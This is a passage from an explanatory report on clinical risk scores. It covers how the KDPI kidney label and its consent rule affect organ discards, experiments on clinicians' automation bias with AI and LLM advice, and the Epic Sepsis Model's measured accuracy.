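The trials described so far compared clinicians who received a score, or a prompt based on one, with clinicians who did not. That comparison isn't possible for American transplant surgeons, who all receive a score with every kidney from a dead donor. But the score has a cut-off at 85%, which lets researchers estimate how many kidneys go unused because of their category rather than their quality.

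The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) scores donated kidneys from 0 to 100%, and a higher score means the kidney is likely to fail sooner. Transplant staff call a kidney above 85% a "high-KDPI" kidney. In 2022, 5,454 people died while waiting for a kidney (Stubblefield, 2024, *Information Processing*). Yet the share of recovered kidneys that nobody receives rose from 5.1% in 1988 to 24.6% in 2021 (McDill, 2026, *U.S. kidney transplant system could be missing opportunity to save more lives*).

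### From a donor's history to a percentile

Behind the KDPI is the Kidney Donor Risk Index (KDRI), which estimates how fast a donor's kidneys will fail compared with those of a reference donor. It uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. For a donor over 50 who weighs at least 80 kg and has a creatinine of no more than 1.5 mg/dL, the formula in use until October 2024 comes to:

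z = 0.0128 × (age − 40) + 0.0107 × (age − 50) − 0.00464 × (height in cm − 170) + 0.22 × (creatinine − 1) + points for history

KDRI = e^z

The points are 0.126 for high blood pressure, 0.130 for diabetes, 0.088 for death from a stroke and 0.133 if the donor died because the heart stopped. There were also 0.240 points for hepatitis C and 0.179 for a Black donor until the national transplant network dropped both terms on 31 October 2024, according to *Race and Hepatitis C Status No Longer Included in Calculation* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

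Suppose a 61-year-old donor was 170 cm tall, had high blood pressure and a creatinine of 1, and died of a stroke. Then z = 0.269 + 0.118 + 0.126 + 0.088 = 0.601, and the KDRI is 1.82. The formula predicts that this donor's kidneys will fail at 1.82 times the rate of kidneys from a 40-year-old of the same size who did not have high blood pressure or die of a stroke.

To get the KDPI, the network divides the KDRI by the median for kidneys recovered in the previous year and looks up the result in a table of percentiles, which it also updates every year. Crannell, Perkins and colleagues (2022) list the medians and limits in *Deceased donor kidneys are discarded at higher rates when labeled as high*. For 2017 the median was 1.211, which gives the 61-year-old's kidneys a value of 1.51. That is above the 85% limit of 1.47, so they would have been high-KDPI. For 2019 the median was 1.290, which gives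 a value of 1.41. That is below the limit of 1.46, so the same kidneys would not have been high-KDPI.

The index doesn't rank kidneys very well. Its AUC was 0.62 when its developers published it, and only 0.58 for telling kidneys in the second quarter of the scale from those in the third, so a difference of one or two percentiles means very little. How long kidneys last also doesn't change suddenly at the 85% cut-off. Crannell and colleagues explain that the network chose this value because about 15% of donors had been in the high-risk category of an older system.

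### What happens above 85%

A surgeon may accept or refuse a kidney with any KDPI. The organisation that recovers the kidney offers it to candidates in batches, following a ranked list. A kidney usually remains usable for up to 48 hours, and each candidate's transplant team usually has an hour to answer. The KDPI appears near the top of the team's screen, just after the donor's age. Patients keep their place on the list when their team refuses a kidney, and they often learn of the refusal only afterwards, if at all.

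Kidneys with a KDPI above 85% are subject to an additional rule that the surgeon can't waive. They are offered only to candidates who have agreed beforehand, in writing, to consider them. The KDPI is advisory for the surgeon, but it partly determines which surgeons get an offer.

A high KDPI could therefore leave a kidney unused in three ways. First, a doctor with an eligible patient sees the high number and refuses the kidney. Second, staff have to explain the risks and collect a signature, which takes time and may put patients off. Third, patients who have not signed never get the offer, even if they and their surgeons would have accepted that particular kidney. The paperwork is part of the reason patients don't sign, but some understand the choice and say no.

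The pool of potential recipients for high-KDPI kidneys shrinks a great deal, even among older patients, who are the usual recipients. In *Differences in Willingness to Accept High-KDPI Kidneys Across Transplant Centers*, Miller, Wood and colleagues counted 32,469 patients on the waiting list on 2 September 2024 who had joined it at 60 or older. Of these, 13,105 (40%) had not indicated that they would accept high-KDPI offers.

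Asking candidates in advance is meant to reduce the time a kidney spends in storage, by sending offers straight to people who are likely to accept. *Essays in Health Economics* (Bae, 2024) reports that the older system had a similar rule for this reason, and that 49.3% of adult candidates had opted in. The risk is that too few people remain on the list to find someone who will accept the kidney.

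### The same risk under two labels

Because the KDRI at the cut-off changes each year, kidneys with the same underlying risk can be above the cut-off in one year and below it in another. A kidney at 85% in 2016 would have been at 80% in 2019, and one at 85% in 2020 would have been at 89% in 2014. Crannell and colleagues selected kidneys with a KDRI between 1.785 and 1.849, which were high-KDPI in 2015–2017 but not in 2018–2020. The 61-year-old donor's kidneys would belong to this group.

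Of the 1,186 kidneys recovered while the label applied, 44.9% went unused, compared with 39.1% of the 1,666 recovered when it no longer did. The difference is 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1 to 9.5 if each kidney is treated as independent. The real uncertainty is greater, because two kidneys from one donor are often both used or both unused.

The comparison across years is more informative than the usual one between kidneys above and below the line, because the average KDRI was 1.82 in both groups. The line had moved because of changes among other donors, which don't affect how long a given kidney will last. For the usual comparison, Crannell, Perkins and Kling reported in a conference abstract, *Identical Kidneys Are Discarded at Higher Rates When Labeled as High KDPI* (2022), that 45.1% of kidneys with a KDPI of 86–90% went unused, compared with 36.2%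 of those at 81–85%. Some of that gap must be due to the kidneys above the line being worse.

Between those years, however, the share of donors who had died because the heart stopped rose from 22.0% to 33.6%, and the share with hepatitis C rose from 4.2% to 9.5%. Two groups with the same average KDRI can therefore contain different kinds of kidneys. HRSA says in *Six-Month Monitoring Shows Expected Progress After KDPI Policy Change* that the network removed hepatitis C from the formula to better reflect how long these kidneys are likely to work. If the old formula underestimated how long they would work, the later group was somewhat better than its scores indicated, which could explain part of the fall in unused kidneys.

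Surgeons may also have become more willing to accept poor kidneys over time. To check this, Crannell and colleagues fitted a regression to donors with a KDPI of 81–90% and found almost no trend in the number of kidneys transplanted per donor. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to an increase of about 0.04 kidneys per donor over three years. The difference between the groups was 0.17 (0.94 with the label and 1.11 without it), so a gradual change in attitude is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

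The same regression provides weaker evidence of a sudden drop at the 85% cut-off. Donors at 86% provided on average 0.09 fewer transplanted kidneys than donors at 85%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.046). But the number fell by about 0.10 more between 86% and 87%, where no rule or label changes. Use declines across this whole range, so it's hard to see a separate drop at 85% in these figures.

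Crannell and colleagues cite a similar test by Stewart and others, who analysed a period when a calculation error made the displayed KDPI too high. Kidneys that the error pushed over 85% went unused more often, but acceptance did not change for kidneys whose inflated score stayed below 85%. This suggests that crossing the line mattered more than a slightly worse score. Neither study can separate the three routes, though, because a kidney that crosses the line gets the label and the consent requirement together.

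### Jumps at the cut-offs

*Diagnostic Thresholds, Written Consent Requirements, and the Utilization of Scarce Organs* (Bae and Clemens, 2026) compares kidneys just above and just below the cut-offs, using records of all American donors and recipients. This regression discontinuity design does not depend on comparing different years. The share of kidneys that went unused jumped by 2.6 percentage points at the KDPI cut-off. That is less than half the difference between the two groups of years, but within that difference's confidence interval.

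The jumps were larger in the older system, which ran from late 2002 to late 2014 and had only two categories, "standard criteria" and "expanded criteria". The expanded category included every donor aged 60 or over, and donors aged 50 to 59 who met at least two of three conditions: high blood pressure, raised creatinine and death from a stroke. The share of unused kidneys jumped by 4.0 and 5.4 percentage points at the age cut-offs.

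Bae's earlier dissertation examined the cut-off at 60 using about 12,500 kidneys from donors within 32 months of that age. At the cut-off, the share of kidneys that went unused jumped by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 9.2), from about 31%, while the KDRI did not jump. There was also no jump for hearts and livers from the same donors, for kidneys at donor ages 52, 55, 62 and 65, or for kidneys recovered before the system began. These checks make it unlikely that something else about turning 60 explains the result.

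Bae also looked at what happened when the KDPI replaced the two categories in December 2014. Kidneys from donors aged 60 or over lost their high-risk label if their KDPI was 85% or less, and effectively kept one if it was higher. The share that went unused fell by 5.9 percentage points (1.7 to 10.1) among kidneys that lost the label, relative to those that kept one.

The labels may have this effect because doctors investigate a labelled kidney more thoroughly and find more reasons to refuse it. Bae and Clemens found that biopsies increased substantially at the age cut-offs of the older system. But biopsies cannot explain the difference that Crannell and colleagues found at the KDPI line, because staff biopsied 86.5% of the kidneys with the label and 86.0% of those without it.

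The consent requirement seems to be more important. Bae and Clemens found that, under both systems, it substantially reduced the number of potential recipients who got an offer before a kidney was discarded. They estimate that this accounts for most of the increase in unused high-KDPI kidneys. If so, surgeons' reactions to the label and all other causes together account for less than half of the 2.6-point increase. Much of what looks like surgeons' caution would then happen before any surgeon has seen the kidney. A possible weakness in this reasoning is that staff may give up sooner on a kidney they expect everyone to refuse, which would also reduce the number of offers.

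Perception still has some effect. Bae looked at candidates who had opted in to expanded-criteria offers and were first or second in line for a kidney, so a missing consent form could not have stopped the offer. Their refusals were 3.9 percentage points more frequent once the donor was 60. The increase was 6.3 points when the donor had at most one of the three conditions, and 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant, when the donor had two or three. The label seems to have mattered most for kidneys that otherwise looked good.

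### When only the number was new

Researchers can also isolate the effect of perception by studying a period when surgeons could see the KDPI but it did not affect who got an offer. The KDPI first appeared with kidney offers on 26 March 2012, and until December 2014 the advance-consent rule still followed the older categories. The score also added no information, since it combined donor facts already on the screen.

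A study published in 2016 compared the two years before that date with the two years after it. The share of recovered kidneys that went unused was 18.1% before (of 28,636) and 18.3% after (of 29,021). The adjusted odds ratio was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.10), and no band of the KDPI showed a significant change. This suggests that displaying the number did not generally lead to more kidneys going unused.

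But the odds of going unused rose by 42% (7% to 89%) for kidneys that had been "standard" under the older system and now had a KDPI above 85%. These kidneys did not need the advance consent that expanded-criteria kidneys needed, so neither paperwork nor a smaller pool of consenting patients is a likely cause. This is some of the best evidence that a high score alone can lead surgeons to decline a kidney. It is compatible with the lack of an overall change, because surgeons already had a high-risk label to react to before 2012, and most kidneys did not move from a favourable category to an unfavourable one.

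Stubblefield studied the same change using 28 million individual offers. After the KDPI appeared, surgeons' decisions depended on it more. The number of offers needed to place a low-quality kidney rose relative to the number for a high-quality one, but the share of low-quality kidneys that went unused did not rise relative to the share of high-quality ones.

Australia had a similar result after 2016, when it began to show the KDPI with every offer but did not use it to allocate kidneys. *Insights into the labelling effect of KDPI reporting* (Sypek, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) found that refusals became 45% more frequent for kidneys with a KDPI above 80% and 22% more frequent for those in the middle range. The number of unused kidneys did not increase significantly, either overall or among those above 80%. The recipients of these higher-risk kidneys were older than before, and Sypek and colleagues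 think the score may have helped doctors match kidneys to suitable patients. A kidney that will last ten years may suit a 70-year-old better than a 30-year-old.

These results make sense because each kidney can be offered many times. Between 2007 and 2012, American organisations made an average of 229 offers for each organ they recovered. If one surgeon refuses a kidney because of its score, the next can still accept it, and it goes unused only if everyone refuses or time runs out. A consent rule, however, removes a large part of the list at once. That would explain why showing a score can lead to many more refusals with little change in waste, while a rule attached to the score has more effect on whether the kidney is used.

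Some of the refusals probably harm patients. In the 2016 study, people who received one of the relabelled kidneys had a 23% lower risk of death after two years (6% to 44%) than people who stayed on dialysis waiting for a low-KDPI kidney. The estimate is adjusted, but surgeons choose whom to transplant, and recipients may have been healthier in ways the records do not show. Crannell and colleagues also point to France, where 9.1% of kidneys went unused between 2004 and 2014, compared with 17.9% in the United States. British surgeons transplanted riskier kidneys than American surgeons did, with no difference in graft survival after one year. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a label because transplant systems differ in too many other ways, but they suggest that many of the kidneys Americans leave unused would work.

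### The consent rule under review

The national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) has started to reconsider the rule. In July 2025, one of the projects its Kidney Transplantation Committee wanted to pursue was removing high-KDPI consent and adding new requirements for patient education. According to the minutes of a meeting on 24 November (OPTN, 2025), this was by then one of the committee leaders' two priorities, and they hoped to send it for internal policy review in January 2026. The agenda for 15 December (OPTN, 2025) included a review of the project form and a separate discussion of whether to update the KDPI calculation. These were early steps, and Bae and Clemens (2026) still describe the high-KDPI rule as part of the current system.

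Some form of consent may be worth keeping, because a high-KDPI kidney is likely to fail sooner and patients have an interest in knowing that, but the present form may not inform them. Crannell and colleagues cite interviews in which patients were often confused about what the KDPI meant and whether they had agreed to accept a high one. They also could not explain how a transplant might help them live longer. A conversation about the particular kidney might inform patients better than a signature given months or years earlier, but the team would have to hold it within the hour allowed for answering the offer.

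Dropping the requirement would remove the paperwork and enlarge the pool, but surgeons would still see the number on their screens. Crannell and colleagues suggest two other changes. One is to move the label to about 90%, where they argue that the risk is higher, based on the national registry's models. Kidneys between 85% and 90% would then lose the label, but those just above 90% would probably have the same problem. The other is to show surgeons the KDRI itself. A kidney's score would then no longer depend on the previous year's donors, but few surgeons are used to reading the KDRI.

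## Following wrong advice

A clinician can go wrong by trusting an inaccurate score or by overreacting to an accurate one, as a surgeon may do when refusing a kidney because of its label.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice. A doctor might send a patient to intensive care because of a deterioration score of 80, even though the patient's breathing, blood pressure and blood tests are normal. In an error of omission, the clinician overlooks a problem because no alert appeared. A nurse might pay less attention to a patient with a score of 30 and not notice that he has become confused.

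Most medical experiments on automation bias test how clinicians respond to wrong computer advice when diagnosing from scans or written cases. A wrong prognostic score could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Bias and reasonable reliance

A doctor can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 75 diagnoses out of 100 right and a computer system gets 90 right. If the doctor cannot tell which 10 of the system's answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept all 100. Some of those 10 will be cases the doctor would have got right alone. Anyone who looked only at those cases would conclude that the system made the doctor less accurate, even though accepting its answers raised overall accuracy from 75% to 90%.

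Reliance becomes bias when a clinician gives too little weight to evidence that the advice is wrong for this patient, or stops looking for such evidence. To tell reliance from bias, researchers need to know how well clinicians do with correct advice, with wrong advice and with no advice. Many experiments leave out the no-advice condition.

### How far advice moves an estimate

When the advice is a number, researchers can measure its influence directly. The clinician makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. Then

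weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 40% chance of surviving two weeks. An algorithm estimates 80%, and the doctor settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25, because the doctor moved a quarter of the way toward the algorithm's estimate. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. It is undefined if the doctor's first estimate already equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero.

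Giving the algorithm a high weight can be right. If the doctor and the algorithm are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best final estimate is the average of their two estimates, which means a weight of 0.5. The doctor in the example would then be giving the algorithm too little weight. If the algorithm were worthless, any weight above 0 would be too much.

Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) used this measure in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*. They asked 283 palliative care staff, nearly all in the UK, to estimate the two-week survival of five patients with advanced cancer. Everyone got the same advice, which came from a validated algorithm. Half knew this, and the other half believed that it came from a doctor or a nurse. Those who knew gave the advice an average weight of 0.44, compared with 0.31 among those who believed it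 came from a colleague (difference 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.18).

The participants therefore trusted an algorithm more than a colleague who gave identical advice. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because they told the algorithm group that the tool was as accurate as a doctor or nurse. A weight of 0.44 is also not excessive for a tool of that accuracy. Individual weights varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.36, so some people barely changed their estimates while others adopted the advice almost completely. A changed estimate does not always lead to different care. In MARS-ED, doctors who saw a mortality score changed the plan for only one patient in 644.

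In an experiment, Gaube and others gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, according to the critical review *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026). Some of what researchers call automation bias may simply be how doctors take advice when they are unsure.

### Experiments with planted errors

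*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment in this field. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

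When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%.

These falls are large, but they include both the harm of wrong suggestions and the loss of help from correct ones. The two can't be separated because the radiologists did not read the images without suggestions. It's also unclear whether they relied on the system too much. Copying every suggestion in the 40 test cases would have given 70% accuracy. The figures above imply an overall accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced radiologists, 64% for moderately experienced ones and 71% for very experienced ones, so the first two groups would have done better by copying. They might have done better still by ignoring the system, but their accuracy without it is unknown.

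*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) did include a baseline. The trial covered 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each reviewed real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with a prediction from a reasonably accurate model, and others with a prediction from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

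Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. On these figures, biased predictions would cancel the benefit of standard ones if they made up about a fifth of all predictions, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20. If a hospital's model was biased for a smaller share of patients, it could still improve overall accuracy while the affected patients got worse diagnoses than without it.

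Newer experiments have used large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. One group was offered unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other was offered recommendations in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

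Blinded reviewers gave the physicians' reasoning an average score of 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, scores on the three altered cases were about 28 points lower on average with flawed advice. The trial shows that people who are free to ignore a chatbot, and have been trained to doubt it, can still do much worse when its advice is wrong. This trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

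The advice in a study from Ankara was a percentage risk, which is closer to a prognostic score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated the cases and the risk estimates, and two radiologists checked and sometimes adjusted them. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that fitted the expert diagnosis and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

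The ten residents early in their training chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, the figures were 92% and 48%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

In 19.4% of cases where the estimate was wrong but residents had graded the lesion correctly, they still made a management choice that followed the estimate. However, the study was small, and the residents answered an unsupervised online form about fictional patients.

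### Missing what the system did not flag

Errors of omission are harder to study because researchers have to find cases where the system gives no alert but a person working alone would have noticed something. Taib and others (2026), in an experiment that Sánchez reviews, tested ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than a normal screening session.

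The much larger Swedish MASAI trial suggests that such omissions do not outweigh the benefit of AI in practice. It randomised 105,934 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If readers had missed many cancers that the AI did not mark, more women would have developed symptoms of cancer before their next screening. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual readers may still have missed cancers because the AI did not mark them, but the AI's help with other cancers at least made up for those misses.

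Doctors who rely on a system might also search less carefully when it is absent. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, computer marks raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But Budzyń and others found that in colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, this share fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have become less watchful, or the patients may have been different. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

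### Who follows wrong advice, and when

Experience seems to protect clinicians from following wrong advice, though how much varies between studies. Very experienced radiologists still lost nearly half their accuracy in the mammography experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw brain scans with and without false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

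Skill at the particular task probably matters more than years in medicine. The advanced residents in Ankara had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. Bruun and colleagues found that weight of advice was almost the same among staff with more and less than 15 years of clinical work, but staff with up to five years in palliative care moved further towards the advice than those with more. This evidence about experience is not experimental, because researchers can't assign experience at random.

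How easily a clinician can check the advice probably matters too. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this idea directly. If it's right, prognostic scores are a difficult case, because a doctor can't tell whether a patient's risk of death is 11% or 22% by examining the patient, or even by learning later that the patient died.

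Doctors can be misled by advice that lists alternatives as well as by advice that sounds too certain, a common concern with chatbots because their answers are fluent. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses adopted that choice 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis, with or without step-by-step reasoning. A list may seem to cover every possibility. The comparison is uncertain, however, because the model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

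There is less evidence on time pressure. An editorial on the trial by Jabbour and colleagues argued that the usual time pressures would probably make such errors worse, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. This is plausible, since checking takes time, but none of these experiments compared hurried clinicians with unhurried ones. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice.

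### Training and explanations as remedies

A common proposal is to teach clinicians how AI fails. In the Pakistani trial, physicians still made substantial errors after a 20-hour course. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. Training in the medical task looks more promising, given the results for advanced residents, but hospitals often want AI advice where specialists are scarce.

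Another proposal is to show clinicians explanations of the system's predictions, so that they can see when a prediction has a faulty basis. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a chest X-ray that most affected the model's prediction. For the model that predicted pneumonia in older patients, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician who noticed this should have discounted the prediction.

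The heatmaps helped little. With the biased model, clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the standard model, their accuracy rose above baseline by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

Other studies of image explanations have had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap, so most of the improvement came from the prediction. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students heatmaps and confidence percentages from a model that was right about only 12 of 21 sets of X-rays. This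 feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful as a safeguard.

Showing radiologists a model's written reasoning has worked better. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors.

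The detailed results only weakly support that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as without it (25% to 31%). The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of diagnoses right, compared with 75%). An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But among cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists got 94% of these cases right with it, 96% with a list of diagnoses and 90% with a single diagnosis. The reasoning may have made radiologists more willing to accept good advice without making them much better at rejecting bad advice.

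A more successful approach is to show clinicians which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of assessments by three other language models. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

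The traffic light works as a second opinion, so it helps only if the other models detect the error. They may detect an error that a researcher inserted into a sound answer more easily than one that a model made itself, because models with similar training may make the same mistake. A test using models' own errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

### Good advice that doctors discard

Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 American physicians to work through difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

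The physicians therefore had access to much better answers than their own but made little use of them. Perhaps they asked the model the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the language model alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists.

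Doctors can be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined how second readers of mammograms responded to a first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Overall accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

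A general tendency to obey machines doesn't easily explain these results. The same doctor may accept a wrong answer that looks plausible and reject a right one that looks strange, in both cases because the doctor can't tell which answers are right. Making doctors more suspicious of AI would reduce the first mistake but increase the second.

### From planted errors to real patients

Experiments with planted errors show that clinicians can be misled, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez considers far higher than the error rate of systems in clinical use. In both trials by Qazi and colleagues, the error rate was 50% for the affected physicians. Researchers choose such high rates because a study with one error in 100 cases would need very many participants.

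Doctors may follow wrong advice less often with real patients than in experiments, because they can repeat an examination, ask a colleague or wait an hour to see what happens, and have a strong reason to get the answer right. But they may also be tired, have 20 other patients and have seen the system give good advice for months, which could make them follow it more often. No one has measured the net effect.

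*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, offers some reassurance. It compared the notes of specialists who had a chatbot's help with those of specialists who did not. A computer classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so the specialists do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison can't show what they did when an assessment was wrong.

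Most of the language-model experiments used versions of GPT-4, and newer models make fewer mistakes. This changes how often clinicians see a wrong answer and whether checking the answers helps. It does not make clinicians less likely to follow a wrong answer when they see one, because in most of these experiments the researchers decided how many answers would be wrong.

Suppose that doctors reject 70% of wrong advice and 8% of right advice, which is close to the rates for radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. If a system is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the doctors reject 140 wrong answers and 64 right ones. Their review helps if they replace most of the wrong answers with right ones. If a better system is wrong in only 20 cases, they reject 14 wrong answers and 78 right ones, and accuracy would be higher if they accepted everything. At these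 rates, the doctors' review lowers accuracy when the system's error rate is below about 10%.

Doctors would probably adapt to the better system by trusting it more. If they came to reject only 1% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, they would discard about 10 right answers and catch 2 of the 20 errors. Far fewer patients would be harmed than with the worse system, where doctors accepted 60 wrong answers, but doctors would provide almost no protection against the errors that remain.

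Those errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients. A model that predicts pneumonia in everyone over 80 could have a low error rate in a hospital with few patients of that age. Doctors there would have good reason to trust the model, even though it would wrongly predict pneumonia in nearly every 85-year-old with heart failure.

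## Accuracy across hospitals, patient groups and years

A model's error rate can also differ between hospitals and change over the years, so the accuracy a vendor reports may not hold where a doctor uses the score. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning.

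### What one hospital's alerts found

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression that produced a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

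With a threshold of 6, which was in Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the model flagged 843 and missed 1,709. Therefore

sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

positive predictive value = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. The other 6,128 alerts were false, about seven for every true one. A random selection of 6,971 stays would be expected to include about 463 cases of sepsis, so the model did only modestly better than chance.

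Even a correct alert helps only if staff have not already acted. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit doctors and ward nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have caught more cases of sepsis, and the model missed two-thirds of them even at the low threshold.

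Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and left out scores from after the clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's analysis answered a question of little use to a hospital, though he did not think the analysis was wrong.

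### Reading the doctor's suspicion

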